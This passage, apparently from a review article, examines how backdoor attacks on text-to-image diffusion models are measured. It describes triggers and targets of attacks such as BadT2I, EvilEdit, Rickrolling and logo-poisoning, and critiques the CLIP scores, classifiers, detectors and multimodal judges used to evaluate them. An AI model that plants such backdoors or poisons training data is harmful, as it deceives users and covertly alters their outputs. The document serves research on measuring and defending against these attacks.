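| Triggered prompts, standard backdoor | 30.79 | 103% |
| Target prompts, clean model (ceiling) | 30.31 | 100% |

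The standard backdoor raised the similarity by about 15 points, which is the whole distance from floor to ceiling. The original paper lists the ceiling of 30.31 in the row for the clean encoder, directly above the standard backdoor's 30.79, so a reader could mistake it for the clean model's score on triggered prompts and conclude that the similarity rose by only half a point.

The standard backdoor scores slightly above the ceiling because the ceiling is an average over 35 target prompts, while the backdoors used only the first five of them. Some prompts have a higher CLIP similarity to their images than others. Struppek and colleagues found, for instance, that long and elaborate target prompts scored higher than short ones. The floor and ceiling should therefore come from the same target texts as the attack.

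A position of 23 per cent could mean that about a quarter of the pictures show Rick Astley and the rest show boats on a lake, or that all of them contain a faint trace of the target, so it is not a success rate. The score also does not measure how much a backdoor damages the encoder for ordinary use. The highest values in these experiments, 32.11 and 32.09, came from backdoors with 50 and 100 times the standard weight, and the one with 100 times the weight had ruined the encoder for ordinary use.

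Zhai and colleagues also use a ceiling, which they call the ideal value and draw as a line across their plots. This let them see how far an attack's scores were below the ceiling during training. For both object and style backdoors, the scores levelled off after about 8,000 training steps, so longer training would not have closed any remaining gap.

Without these reference points, scores from different papers are almost impossible to compare. The target-prompt attack that scored 30.79 in Struppek and colleagues' tests scored 23.88 in Lin and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark used a different version of CLIP and a different target (a cat instead of a dog), so the lower score does not show that the attack worked less well. The target text also describes the rest of the scene, so a picture that shows the cat but omits an umbrella mentioned in the text will score lower. This is one reason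 CLIP scores and success rates can rank attacks differently.

### The ratio of target to source

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, combine the two similarities into one number. They study backdoors in LoRAs, small files of extra weights that users add to a generator to give it a new subject or style. In their main experiment, the LoRA draws cars as advertised, but the phrase "cool car" produces a cat, a dog or a plane. Their semantic manipulation index is

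SMI = cos(target text, picture) ÷ [cos(source text, picture) + 0.00001]

where the small constant only guards against division by zero. A value well above 1 indicates that the picture matches the target better than the source.

The paper's own attack, MasqLoRA, had a ratio of 1.43, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro found the target in 99.8 per cent of the pictures. A LoRA trained on the same poisoned data by the ordinary method had a ratio of 0.71 and a success rate of 5.4 per cent. The two ratios are almost exact reciprocals (1 ÷ 0.71 is 1.41), as one would expect if nearly all the pictures in the first set show the target and nearly all those in the second show cars. So 1.43 is probably about as high as the ratio can go in this experiment.

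The limit may be much lower for other targets. Lyu and colleagues report only the ratio, so the cosines in the next table are invented, but lie in the range CLIP normally produces.

| Picture | Target cosine | Source cosine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, where the prompt asked for a car | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.42 |
| A cat in an umbrella, where the prompt asked for a dog in one | 0.31 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
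| A bicycle in black and white, where the prompt asked for a bicycle | 0.31 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| A shapeless blur, where the prompt asked for a car | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1.43 |

The attack succeeds completely in each of the first three rows, yet the ratio falls from 1.42 to 1.07. The cat in the umbrella matches most of the source sentence, and the bicycle matches all of it, so the denominator stays high even though the attack succeeds. A reader who expected the value to be "significantly greater than 1", as Lyu and colleagues put it, might conclude that both attacks failed. In the last row, the ratio is high although the picture resembles neither text, because the ratio doesn't show how large either cosine is. Reporting the two cosines separately would solve both problems.

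The ratio is also not very sensitive to differences between attacks that mostly work. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, BadT2I succeeded in 75.2 per cent of pictures and EvilEdit in 98.3 per cent, but their ratios were 1.32 and 1.38. In a second experiment, with 36 combinations of an artistic style and a category of unsafe content, the success rate ranged from 75.1 to 88.1 per cent, while the ratio stayed between 1.31 and 1.39. The ratio was slightly higher for the combination with the lowest success rate (1.37) than for the one with the highest (1.36).

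### Where CLIP is a poor instrument

All these scores share CLIP's weaknesses, which matter most when the target is a small or precise change. CLIP represents the whole image as one vector and the whole text as another, so a change to a small part of either may barely alter the angle between them.

The target score may not detect a change in the number of objects. Lin and colleagues built a backdoor that makes a model generate a picture of three dogs when the prompt asks for one. A picture of one dog already matches the text "three dogs" in most respects, and when Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, they found that it was weak at counting. The score could therefore be nearly the same for one, two or three dogs, even though the attack succeeds only if there are three.

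The first difficulty with logos is resolution. The version of CLIP that Struppek and colleagues used, ViT-B/32, shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide. In a picture 512 pixels wide, a logo on a coffee cup might be 40 pixels wide, which shrinks to about 17 pixels and covers less than a third of the area of one square. The lettering is probably illegible at that size, and CLIP's embedding must also represent the cup, the desk and everything else in the scene. ViT-L/14, the version in Lin and colleagues' benchmark, uses smaller squares but shrinks the picture to the same size.

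Lin and colleagues' results for patches support the same conclusion. BadT2I reproduced its patch almost perfectly, yet its target CLIP score was 25.54, practically the same as the 25.64 for pictures from clean prompts. The target text presumably described the scene and left out the patch, which would be hard to describe in words. If so, the score indicates that the scene was preserved but doesn't measure whether the patch appeared.

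Attribute binding, meaning which property belongs to which object, is even harder to measure. "A red cup beside a blue bicycle" and "a blue cup beside a red bicycle" contain the same words. CLIP's training batches rarely contain two captions that differ only in this way, so training did little to make the model distinguish them. A backdoor that swapped the two colours could succeed every time with almost no change in either the target or the source score.

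Even an unaltered copy of CLIP may make the same errors as the generator whose images it scores. Lin and colleagues scored images with ViT-L/14, which also supplied the generator's text encoder. If this model fails to distinguish two descriptions, the generator may draw the wrong one and the score may not reflect the mistake. Struppek and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring with a different CLIP model, though it belongs to the same family as the generator's text encoder and was trained in the same way.

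Before examining any backdoor, a researcher can use the floor and ceiling to check whether CLIP suits a particular target. If the target is "three dogs", the researcher has the clean model draw "a dog" and "three dogs", discards the pictures with the wrong number of dogs, and scores both sets against "three dogs". The first set gives the floor and the second gives the ceiling. For Struppek and colleagues' targets, the floor and ceiling were almost 15 points apart, with standard deviations of just under 3. If the scores for the two sets of dog pictures are only half a point apart, a low target score is no evidence that the attack failed, and the researcher needs to replace CLIP with a judge that can count the dogs.

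## Success rates counted by classifiers, captioning models and logo detectors

A success rate requires a yes-or-no answer for every image, which a CLIP score doesn't provide by itself. Researchers get that answer from a classifier, from a captioning model whose output they search for the target's name, or from a detector for one particular logo. All three methods make errors, which affect the measured success rate.

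### Classifiers trained for one backdoor

Zhai and colleagues trained separate two-class classifiers for the patches, objects and styles in their BadT2I attack, all of them ResNets, a standard type of image-recognition network. For patches, they used 10,000 photographs from MS-COCO and added the target patch to make the second class. For objects, they used MS-COCO photographs containing either the original object or its replacement. For styles, they generated pictures with clean Stable Diffusion from 10,000 captions, with and without an added phrase such as "oil painting". The patch and style classifiers were more than 95 per cent accurate, and the object classifiers more than 90 per cent.

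They then put the trigger into 1,000 captions, generated the pictures and counted how many the classifier assigned to the target.

| Kind of target | Target | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Detailed landscape | 97.8 |
| Patch | Smiling face drawn in lines | 88.5 |
| Patch | The letter M | 98.8 |
| Object | Cat in place of a dog | 65.8 |
| Object | Bicycle in place of a motorbike | 73.0 |
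| Style | Black-and-white photograph | 75.7 |
| Style | Watercolour | 60.1 |
| Style | Oil painting | 64.9 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion is more vulnerable to patches than to changes of object or style. That may well be true, but the object classifiers were also the least accurate, and an error rate near 10 per cent can move a success rate a long way. Suppose the target is really present in a share p of the pictures. If the classifier recognises a share h of those, and wrongly counts a share f of the others, the measured rate r is

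r = p · h + (1 − p) · f, so that p = (r − f) ÷ (h − f)

Accuracy alone does not determine h and f. The next table shows the true rate that would produce the 65.8 per cent for cats if accuracy were exactly 90 per cent on a test set with equal numbers of both classes.

| How the classifier errs | h | f | True rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in both directions | 0.90 | 0.10 | 70 |
| Only by missing cats | 0.80 | 0.00 | 82 |
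| Only by counting other pictures as cats | 1.00 | 0.20 | 57 |

For bicycles, the same calculation gives a true rate of up to 91 per cent, which is higher than the measured rate for the smiling face. Papers that count with a classifier should therefore give h and f separately, since a reader can't correct the count from the accuracy alone.

Accuracy on the test set may also not carry over to generated pictures. The object classifiers were trained on photographs, in which an animal is clearly a dog or clearly a cat. A backdoor that only partly works might produce an animal with a cat's face on a dog's body, or a blur that is neither, and a two-class classifier would still have to label it as one or the other. The style classifiers avoid this problem because they were trained on the generator's own output, but their labels came from the prompts. If the clean model produced something like a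 photograph when prompted for a "watercolor painting", that picture was still labelled a watercolour in the training data. A success then means that the triggered picture resembles what the clean model produces when a user asks for the style, which seems a fair standard for a backdoor.

Comparisons between success rates measured with the same classifier are more reliable than the rates themselves, because the classifier's errors affect both sides. Zhai and colleagues put a patch, an object and a style backdoor into one model, then compared the results with those for the same targets in separate models. The patch backdoor's success rate was 98.1 per cent in the shared model and 97.8 per cent in its own, the object backdoor's was 61.8 and 65.8 per cent, and the style backdoor's was 72.9 and 75.7 per cent. The drops for the object and style backdoors are small enough that chance could account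 for much of them.

Another of their experiments helps check the patch classifier. They ran triggered prompts through ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model rates as out of place, at three settings. As the filter became more aggressive, the success rate for the landscape patch fell from 97.8 per cent to 82.2, 65.7 and finally 17.8, as it should when more triggers are deleted. The last figure also limits the false alarms in that test, because the rate would have been higher if the classifier had wrongly counted more than 17.8 per cent of unpatched pictures.

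Jiang and colleagues built a style classifier in almost the same way for their two-part backdoor, which targeted Van Gogh's style. The classifier was right more than 98 per cent of the time, and the attack succeeded in 93.85 or 94.24 per cent of pictures, depending on the trigger. These rates are far above the 60 to 76 per cent for BadT2I's styles, but the classifiers and styles were different. Van Gogh's brushwork is easy to recognise, while a watercolour can look much like other soft illustrations. Determining which attack is stronger would require testing both with the same target style and classifier.

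### Classifiers made for general use

Training a new classifier for every target takes time, so other researchers use an existing one. According to Vice and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, TrojDiff, a paper on attacking diffusion models that take no prompt, counted an image as a success if a classifier assigned it to the target class. The attack's success rates ranged from 79.3 to 99.6 per cent. One of the datasets was CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, so every possible target had a label.

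Text-to-image models can draw far more than any fixed list of categories covers. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines success in terms of the whole prompt. If the trigger is "beautiful cat" and the target is "gun", the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat" should produce a picture that fits "a photo of a gun". The paper reports success rates of up to 100 per cent, and up to 90 per cent after 1,500 steps of further training.

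A general classifier can check only part of that definition. Many ready-made classifiers use the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These include revolvers and rifles but not guns in general, so the evaluator has to decide which labels count. Another backdoor in *EvilEdit* turns stop signs into speed limit signs, but ImageNet has a single category for street signs, so the label would be the same whether or not the backdoor had worked. The label also covers only the main object, not the rest of the scene. A gun on a blank background would count as a success even if the prompt asked for a rooftop.

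CLIP is not limited to fixed categories, because a researcher can write any labels and CLIP will pick the closest. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) used an unaltered CLIP to decide whether the backdoor had changed the concept in the picture. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) did the same when testing whether small changes to a prompt would disable its trigger. The success rate was 99 or 100 per cent for all six triggers without the defence, which reduced it to zero for four of them and to 28 and 30 per cent for the other two.

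These results are so clear partly because the targets look very different from the original objects. In one backdoor that Chew and colleagues tested, "beautiful car" produces a chow chow, a breed of dog, while the misspelling "beautful car" produces a car. Hardly any judge would confuse the two, but a target that resembled the original object would be much harder to tell apart from it.

*Tuning Just Enough*, a recent study of backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3, fine-tuned CLIP into a two-way classifier for each target object or style, much as Zhai and colleagues had done with ResNets. For whole scenes and actions, where a suitable classifier is hard to train, it used yes-or-no questions to BLIP, a model that can caption images and answer simple questions about them. For example, one backdoor makes a person touch an animal instead of pointing at it, so the question was whether the person was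 touching the animal.

The success rates were 97.8 per cent or more for scenes, objects and styles, but only 76 or 77 per cent for actions. *Tuning Just Enough* suggests that actions are harder to manipulate. The lower rates could also arise because the clean generator often fails to draw the action, or because BLIP often fails to recognise it. Measuring a ceiling would help to separate these explanations, as it does for CLIP scores. A researcher could prompt the clean model directly for a boy touching a dog and count how often BLIP answers yes. If BLIP did so for only 77 per cent of the pictures, the backdoor would already be working about as well as it could.

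The study also lists a success rate of exactly 0 for the clean model in every category. These rates would be surprising if they were measured, because a clean model asked for a boy pointing at a dog will sometimes draw the two in contact. The zeros may only mean that the clean model has no backdoor.

The same study retested EvilEdit with an object target. The success rate was 100 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5, in line with the original claim, but 46 per cent on the larger model SDXL. A success rate measured on one generator may therefore not hold for others.

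### Five measures for branded pictures

Vice and colleagues found it difficult to compare their attacks with earlier ones, because some papers had used pixel errors, others CLIP scores and others various classifiers. They proposed a common set of five measures and applied it to attacks in which the triggers were "burger", "coffee" and "drink" and the targets were the brands McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. They took their prompts from MS-COCO captions to imitate ordinary use, and evaluated about 21,000 images.

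An unaltered CLIP sorted each triggered image under one of three labels, namely the ordinary object, the brand, or anything else. BLIP also wrote a caption for each image. For N images, the measures are

classification success = (images labelled as the brand) ÷ N

caption success = (images whose caption names the brand) ÷ N

robustness = (images labelled as either the brand or the ordinary object) ÷ N

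confidence = (1/N) · Σ P_brand(i)

change in utility = |U_clean − U_backdoored|, where U = (1/N) · Σ P_prompt(i)

P_brand(i) is the probability CLIP assigns to the brand label for image i. The last measure uses only prompts without a trigger, and P_prompt(i) is CLIP's probability that image i matches its own prompt.

The table gives the results for three generators. Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF are, like Stable Diffusion, openly released diffusion models.

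| Generator | Part altered | Classification success (%) | Caption success (%) | Robustness (%) | Confidence | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Tokenizer | 47.2 | 11.8 | 87.3 | 0.503 | 0.000 |
| Stable Diffusion | Text encoder | 87.9 | 39.4 | 94.9 | 0.834 | 0.020 |
| Stable Diffusion | Denoising network | 75.7 | 25.0 | 92.4 | 0.726 | 0.007 |
| Kandinsky | Tokenizer | 69.8 | 20.5 | 94.3 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
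| Kandinsky | Text encoder | 68.7 | 25.1 | 97.5 | 0.671 | 0.007 |
| Kandinsky | Denoising network | 59.8 | 29.0 | 97.3 | 0.619 | 0.007 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Tokenizer | 87.5 | 34.3 | 99.4 | 0.840 | 0.000 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Text encoder | 71.4 | 17.1 | 97.0 | 0.694 | 0.041 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Denoising network | 66.8 | 7.8 | 98.3 | 0.626 | 0.008 |

### Why the two success rates differ

Classification success is much higher than caption success in every row. For the text-encoder attack on Stable Diffusion, the gap is 48.5 points, and the classifier and the captioning model probably both contribute to it.

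The classifier's problem is the forced choice. CLIP turns the similarities between an image and the labels into probabilities:

P(label j) = exp(100 · cos_j) ÷ Σ exp(100 · cos_k)

where the sum runs over all three labels. The factor of 100 makes very small differences decisive. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.27 to the brand, 0.26 to plain coffee and 0.22 to the third label. The probabilities are then 73 per cent, 27 per cent and less than 1 per cent, so the picture counts as branded because of a difference of one hundredth. An unbranded paper cup with a green sleeve could easily tip the balance that far. The third label doesn't help, because plain coffee is not "anything else". The clean model's base rate of about one in seven therefore mixes mistakes of this kind with logos the model really drew.

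In a separate experiment, Vice and colleagues replaced words in ordinary captions with nonsense triggers, such as "C47" for "cat", which were supposed to make the backdoored model draw something from McDonald's. CLIP counted the brand in 87.0 per cent of 1,600 pictures. The prompts were about cats, trees and bikes, so this result avoids the confusion between plain and branded food in the prompt. But a burger without a logo could still have counted as a success, because it is far closer to "McDonald's" than to a cat. The rate is therefore good evidence that the trigger changed the subject of the picture, but weaker evidence that it produced a logo.

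Captions can instead omit a brand that is visible in the picture. Vice and colleagues limited each caption to the length of the original prompt. BLIP also chose the most probable word at each position, so if "cup" is slightly more probable than "Starbucks", the caption will contain "cup" every time, however clear the logo is. BLIP's training data included MS-COCO, whose captions mostly describe everyday scenes and seldom mention brands.

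The attack on the tokenizer gives a rough idea of how many logos the captions miss. It adds the brand's name to the tokenised prompt and leaves the rest of the generator unchanged, so the model draws roughly what it would draw if the user had asked for the brand. With DeepFloyd-IF, CLIP labelled 87.5 per cent of these pictures as branded, but the captions named the brand in only 34.3 per cent. Vice and colleagues take the CLIP figure as a sign that this generator had learned the brands during its original training. If they are right, most of the logos were in the pictures and the captions missed them.

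Caption success is probably an underestimate, because captioning models rarely name a brand that isn't in the image. Classification success is more likely to be an overestimate, although CLIP can also miss a small logo. The true success rate of the text-encoder attack on Stable Diffusion is therefore probably between 39.4 and 87.9 per cent.

The ratio of caption success to classification success varies between attacks, so the choice of measure can change how the attacks rank. Caption success is 48 per cent of classification success for the denoising-network attack on Kandinsky, but only 12 per cent for the one on DeepFloyd-IF. On Kandinsky, classification ranks the denoising-network attack as the weakest, behind the almost equally strong tokenizer and text-encoder attacks, which is how Vice and colleagues describe them, but captions rank it as the strongest. Someone would have to look at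 the images to find out which order is right.

### What the other three measures add

Robustness counts the ordinary object as well as the brand because this attack should leave the subject of the picture unchanged. The same measure would make little sense for a backdoor that turns dogs into cats, because a picture of a dog would raise the score even though the attack had failed.

Subtracting classification success from robustness gives the share of pictures with the ordinary label, which helps explain why an attack did not succeed more often. According to CLIP, 40.1 per cent of pictures from the tokenizer attack on Stable Diffusion had the ordinary label, and 12.7 per cent showed neither the object nor the brand. For the denoising-network attack on DeepFloyd-IF, the figures were 31.5 and 1.8 per cent. Most of the failures in both cases were ordinary pictures of food or drink, which would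 have given a user no reason to suspect an attack.

High robustness does not prove that a picture still shows the requested subject, however. A picture filled by a Starbucks logo, with no coffee in it, would get the brand label and count as robust. The backdoored models also had higher robustness than the clean models in all nine experiments, which may be a warning sign. Many MS-COCO captions mention a drink only as one item on a crowded table, and a clean model's picture of that table might well get the label "anything else". If the backdoor makes the drink large and central, robustness rises even though more of the requested scene is missing.

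Confidence is an average probability, so it can't be read as a success rate. For example, if the brand label has a probability of 0.6 in each of five pictures, all five count as successes. If it has a probability of 1 in three pictures and 0 in the other two, the success rate is 60 per cent. The confidence is 0.6 in both cases. In the table, confidence is always within five points of classification success, probably because the factor of 100 pushes most probabilities close to 0 or 1, so it adds little information to the success rate. It also isn't an independent check, since both numbers come from the same CLIP model and the same three labels.

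The change in utility is measured on prompts without a trigger. It is zero for the tokenizer attacks, because they leave the networks unchanged, and at most 0.041 for the others. It is a difference between two averages, so it can miss damage. For example, it would be zero if the match with the prompt got worse for half the prompts and better by the same amount for the other half.

### Detectors that look for one logo

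A detector can pick up logos that are too small for CLIP because it first finds regions that might contain a logo, then examines each one separately. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used this method to count logos in generated images.

Jang and colleagues' attack hides a logo in many training images, and a model trained on them starts to draw the logo in response to ordinary prompts, without a trigger. The attack is therefore not a backdoor in the sense used here, and its main results describe how often the logo appears in general. The same counting method would work equally well for pictures generated with a trigger, and Jang and colleagues also ran a version with triggers.

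The detector first uses OWLv2, a program that finds objects from a written description, to mark every region that might match the word "logo". It then uses DINOv2, a network that turns images into vectors, to compare each region with a set of reference pictures of the target logo. A picture counts as containing the logo if any region's average similarity to the reference pictures is above 0.5. The logo inclusion rate is the share of pictures that meet this test. Jang and colleagues measured it on 100 images per model, generated from prompts that were not in the training data and did not mention logos.

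The next table gives the rates for SDXL, trained on pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. One version with a trigger paired the logo with captions that contained the phrase "4K, high quality", and the other paired it with pictures of backpacks.

| Share of training images with the logo | No trigger (%) | "4K, high quality" (%) | "backpack" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5 | 8.5 |
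| 5% | – | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| 10% | – | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| 25% | 10.5 | 65.0 | 78.5 |
| 50% | 25.6 | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0 | – | – |

At 25 per cent, the phrase "4K, high quality" raised the rate from 10.5 to 65.0 per cent. The rate for backpacks was higher still, but this may be due more to the object than to the trigger. A backpack has an obvious place for a logo, while many of the other test prompts, such as one about a giraffe near a bench, do not offer one. Untriggered prompts about similar objects would make a better comparison.

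Even the highest of these rates is below the 87.9 per cent for the three food and drink brands, but the two methods count different things. CLIP can give a brand label to any picture that suggests the brand, while the detector counts only close matches to one design. Jang and colleagues also made up most of the logos in their experiments, and SDXL could not draw the real ones. This is a good choice for measurement because a clean model is unlikely to draw an invented logo, so almost any detection in its pictures would be a false match.

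Jang and colleagues report that the logo detector often mistook other yellow circles for the round, yellow logo of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To reduce such errors, they added versions of each logo in other styles to the reference set. They also showed people and GPT-4o the logo and the pictures that the detector had counted as successes, and both confirmed the logo in 85 per cent of the pictures. The human raters were told to find a hidden logo or symbol in each image, which may have encouraged them to say yes.

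That check measures the detector's precision but not its recall, because nobody looked for missed logos in the pictures it had passed over. The true rate depends on both:

true rate = inclusion rate × precision ÷ recall

If the detector reports an inclusion rate of 45 per cent and its precision is 85 per cent, the true share of pictures containing the logo is 45 per cent if recall is also 85 per cent, but 64 per cent if recall is only 60 per cent. A detector is most likely to miss smudged or very small logos, and a generator could well produce many of them. Checking a random sample of the rejected pictures would take little effort and would give an estimate of recall.

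Jang and colleagues also used the detector to make the training data, repeating the edit on each image until the detector recognised the inserted logo. The model therefore learned from logos that this detector could recognise, and the logos it generates may be easier for this detector to recognise than for another. A second detector that was not used in the attack would give a more independent count.

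Jang and colleagues also report the first-attack epoch, which is the first pass through the training data after which at least one of four generated images contains the logo. Without a trigger, the average was 28 when a quarter of the Midjourney images had the logo, and about 10 when all of them did. A single false match by the logo detector can make this number too low. If the detector wrongly found the logo in 2 per cent of images, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one false match in the 112 images generated over the first 28 epochs. Requiring the logo in several images, or in two epochs in a row, would make the measure much less sensitive to the detector's mistakes.

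## Success rates judged by multimodal language models

A logo detector needs new reference pictures for every logo, and a trained classifier needs new training data for every target. A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text, so a researcher can use the same model for a patch, an object or a style by changing the question. The researcher can also ask it about the rest of the picture, which a success rate does not measure.

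Specific questions are useful because most backdoors change only part of a picture. *BlackMirror* used CLIP similarity to compare pictures with their prompts. The similarities for triggered and clean prompts were clearly different for VillanDiffusion but overlapped heavily for BadT2I and EvilEdit. Asking about the one object that should have changed avoids this problem.

### From a prompt to a list of questions

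Lin and colleagues use such questions throughout their benchmark. Their procedure extracts the objects in a prompt and the words that describe them, turns these into yes-or-no questions, and gives the questions to the judge together with the picture. The answers yield three rates, all for the backdoored model:

ASR = (triggered pictures with a "yes" about the target) ÷ (all triggered pictures)

preservation rate = ("yes" answers about other details in triggered pictures) ÷ (all questions about those details)

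clean accuracy = ("yes" answers about requested details in pictures from clean prompts) ÷ (all such questions)

Suppose the prompt is "a brown dog on a wooden bench beside a bicycle" and the target is black-and-white photography. The next table gives the correct answers for three possible pictures. The wording of the questions is only an illustration.

| Question | Clean prompt | Triggered, whole scene kept | Triggered, bench missing |
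|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a black-and-white photograph? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a dog? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the dog brown? | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a bench? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the bench wooden? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a bicycle? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requested details present | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Clean accuracy here is 100 per cent. The ASR is also 100 per cent, because both triggered pictures are black and white. The preservation rate is 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent.

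That figure is too low, because a black-and-white picture can't show that a dog is brown. The first triggered picture loses a point for this even though it is exactly what the attacker wanted. The preservation rate should cover only details unrelated to the target, and excluding the question about the dog's colour raises it to 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent. The exclusions depend on the target. For a backdoor that replaces dogs with cats, for instance, the rate should leave out the questions about the dog but still count those about the bench and the bicycle.

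In the February 2025 preprint, the judge was GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues presented the final version at NeurIPS later that year. Its abstract refers more generally to a multimodal large language model, but the released results still name GPT-4o. OpenAI issued several dated versions of GPT-4o, so the name alone does not identify the exact judge.

### Similar success, different damage

AlphaNeural, a website that hosts a copy of the benchmark's released results, lists all three rates for two versions of Stable Diffusion. These are the figures for styles and patches:

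| Target | Attack | Stable Diffusion version | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Preservation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Rickrolling | 1.5 | 86.18 | 96.30 | 65.92 |
| Style | BadT2I | 1.5 | 84.82 | 91.30 | 90.68 |
| Style | Rickrolling | 2.0 | 86.94 | 95.50 | 62.89 |
| Style | BadT2I | 2.0 | 88.11 | 89.80 | 91.30 |
| Patch | BadT2I | 1.5 | 84.51 | 99.60 | 89.69 |
| Patch | BiBadDiff | 1.5 | 19.48 | 34.10 | 25.72 |
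| Patch | BadT2I | 2.0 | 90.85 | 67.70 | 67.09 |

On version 1.5, the two style attacks have similar success rates, with Rickrolling's five points higher. But Rickrolling loses about a third of the other details, while BadT2I loses less than a tenth. The gap is slightly larger on version 2.0, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model.

The separate rates do not show how often the style and a requested detail appear in the same picture, though they do set limits. If every picture counts equally, the share of details that survive in a picture with the right style is at least

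ASR + preservation rate − 100%

and at most the smaller of the two rates. On version 1.5, that gives 62 to 66 per cent for Rickrolling and 82 to 91 per cent for BadT2I. The ranges don't overlap, so BadT2I is the better attack for someone who wants the style and the scene together, despite its lower ASR.

Some of Rickrolling's losses may come from its triggers alone rather than from the backdoor. The triggers are mostly look-alike letters, and swapping one into a word can make the word harder for the text encoder to recognise. If the word is "bicycle", a clean model might also leave out the bicycle. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the clean model the same triggered prompts and asking the same questions about its pictures.

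BiBadDiff's patch results also need to be compared with its results without a trigger. Its preservation rate with the trigger is only 25.72 per cent, but its clean accuracy is even lower, at 19.48 per cent. This fits the earlier CLIP evidence that BiBadDiff had damaged the whole generator, so the low preservation rate is weak evidence that the trigger destroys most of the scene.

In three of BadT2I's four rows, however, the preservation rate is 3 to 6 points higher than clean accuracy. A trigger is unlikely to make a model follow its prompt more closely, so the two rates probably come from different prompts or questions, and subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

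The last row may contain an error. AlphaNeural lists the same ASR (67.70 per cent) and preservation rate (67.09 per cent) for an unrelated attack that uses textual inversion to replace an object. Two attacks are unlikely to match to two decimal places on both measures, so someone may have copied one row's figures into the other. The apparent drop in BadT2I's patch success from 99.60 to 67.70 per cent is therefore weak evidence that version 2.0 resists the attack.

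### What other studies ask

Three studies from 2026 also use models that can interpret images, but they set them different tasks.

| Study | Model | Task | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Classify the picture | Whether the rest of the scene survives |
| *BlackMirror* | A vision-language model | Say whether the picture contains a named object | Whether the original object is gone |
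| *Tuning Just Enough*, scenes | BLIP | Say whether the target scene is there | Which parts of the scene are right |
| *Tuning Just Enough*, actions | BLIP | Say whether the people are performing the target action on the animal | Whether the picture shows the right animal |

The tasks can produce different results for the same picture. Suppose the phrase "cool car" should produce a cat, and the model draws a cat sitting on a car. If the judge must choose one class, it may well choose "car", and the attack counts as a failure. If the question is whether the picture contains a cat, the attack counts as a success. The answers to separate questions about each object would show both the cat and the car, and the researcher could then decide whether the cat counts as a replacement for the car.

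*BlackMirror* uses a vision-language model to decide which triggered pictures show the target, and its detector also relies on one. The detector first has the model list the objects in a picture several times, and compares the list with the prompt. It then generates pictures from variations of the prompt and asks about each suspicious object, for example "Does the image contain a cat?" Instead of taking the answer at face value, it computes

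s = exp(l_yes) ÷ [exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no)]

where l_yes and l_no are the model's internal scores for the two answers. If the score for "yes" is higher by 2, s is 0.88. The detector averages s over the pictures for an object that has appeared unexpectedly, and 1 − s for one that has gone missing, then takes the highest average.

Taking the highest value makes sense for detection, since either change is suspicious, but it would be a poor measure of replacement. If every picture shows both a dog and a cat, the average scores might be 0.95 for the cat's presence and 0.05 for the dog's absence. The higher score would make the replacement look successful, while the lower one correctly reflects that the dog is still there.

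Using similar models for the labels and the detector can also make the detector seem more accurate than it is. If both models miss a small target in a picture, the labeling model marks the picture "no attack", the detector does not flag it, and the result counts as correct.

The questions in *Tuning Just Enough* are broader. For whole scenes, BLIP answers a single question, such as whether there is a cat on the table. A "no" could mean that the cat is missing, the table is missing, or the cat is on the floor. For actions, the question mentions only "the people" and "the animal", so BLIP's mistakes about species don't affect the result. This is a sensible way to isolate the action, but a boy touching a horse would count even if the prompt had specified a dog.

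The study's CLIP scores may help explain why the actions (holding, touching and kissing) succeeded in only 76 or 77 per cent of cases. The clean model's target score for actions was 23.18, and the backdoored models scored between 22.97 and 23.19. The clean scores appear to come from prompting the clean model with the target text, because its score of 30.61 for whole scenes would otherwise be implausibly high. If so, the backdoors were about as effective as a direct request, and the remaining failures come from the generator or from BLIP. This evidence is only suggestive, because CLIP may barely distinguish touching an animal from pointing at it.

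### When the question favours a yes

In Lin and colleagues' procedure, "yes" is the favourable answer to every question, so a judge that always answered "yes" would give any attack a perfect ASR, preservation rate and clean accuracy. Even a mild bias towards "yes" makes weak attacks look much stronger, though it hardly affects the results for strong ones. A judge that recognises every real target but also says "yes" to a fifth of the other pictures would raise a true success rate of 5 per cent to 24 per cent, but one of 95 per cent only to 96 per cent.

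Published results show that the commercial judges do not answer "yes" regardless of the picture. GPT-4o answered "no" to about four in five questions about BiBadDiff's clean-prompt pictures. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the LoRA poisoned by the ordinary method as successful in only 5.4 per cent of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9 per cent on SDXL, so it can't have wrongly counted many more than about 5 per cent of the failures as successes.

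Those cases were fairly easy to judge, though, because a ruined picture looks nothing like its prompt, and a car does not look like a cat, a dog or a plane. A picture of a boy whose finger stops just short of a dog is much harder to judge. For such targets, researchers need to test the judge on pictures that nearly meet the criterion, such as the clean model's pictures of a boy pointing at a dog.

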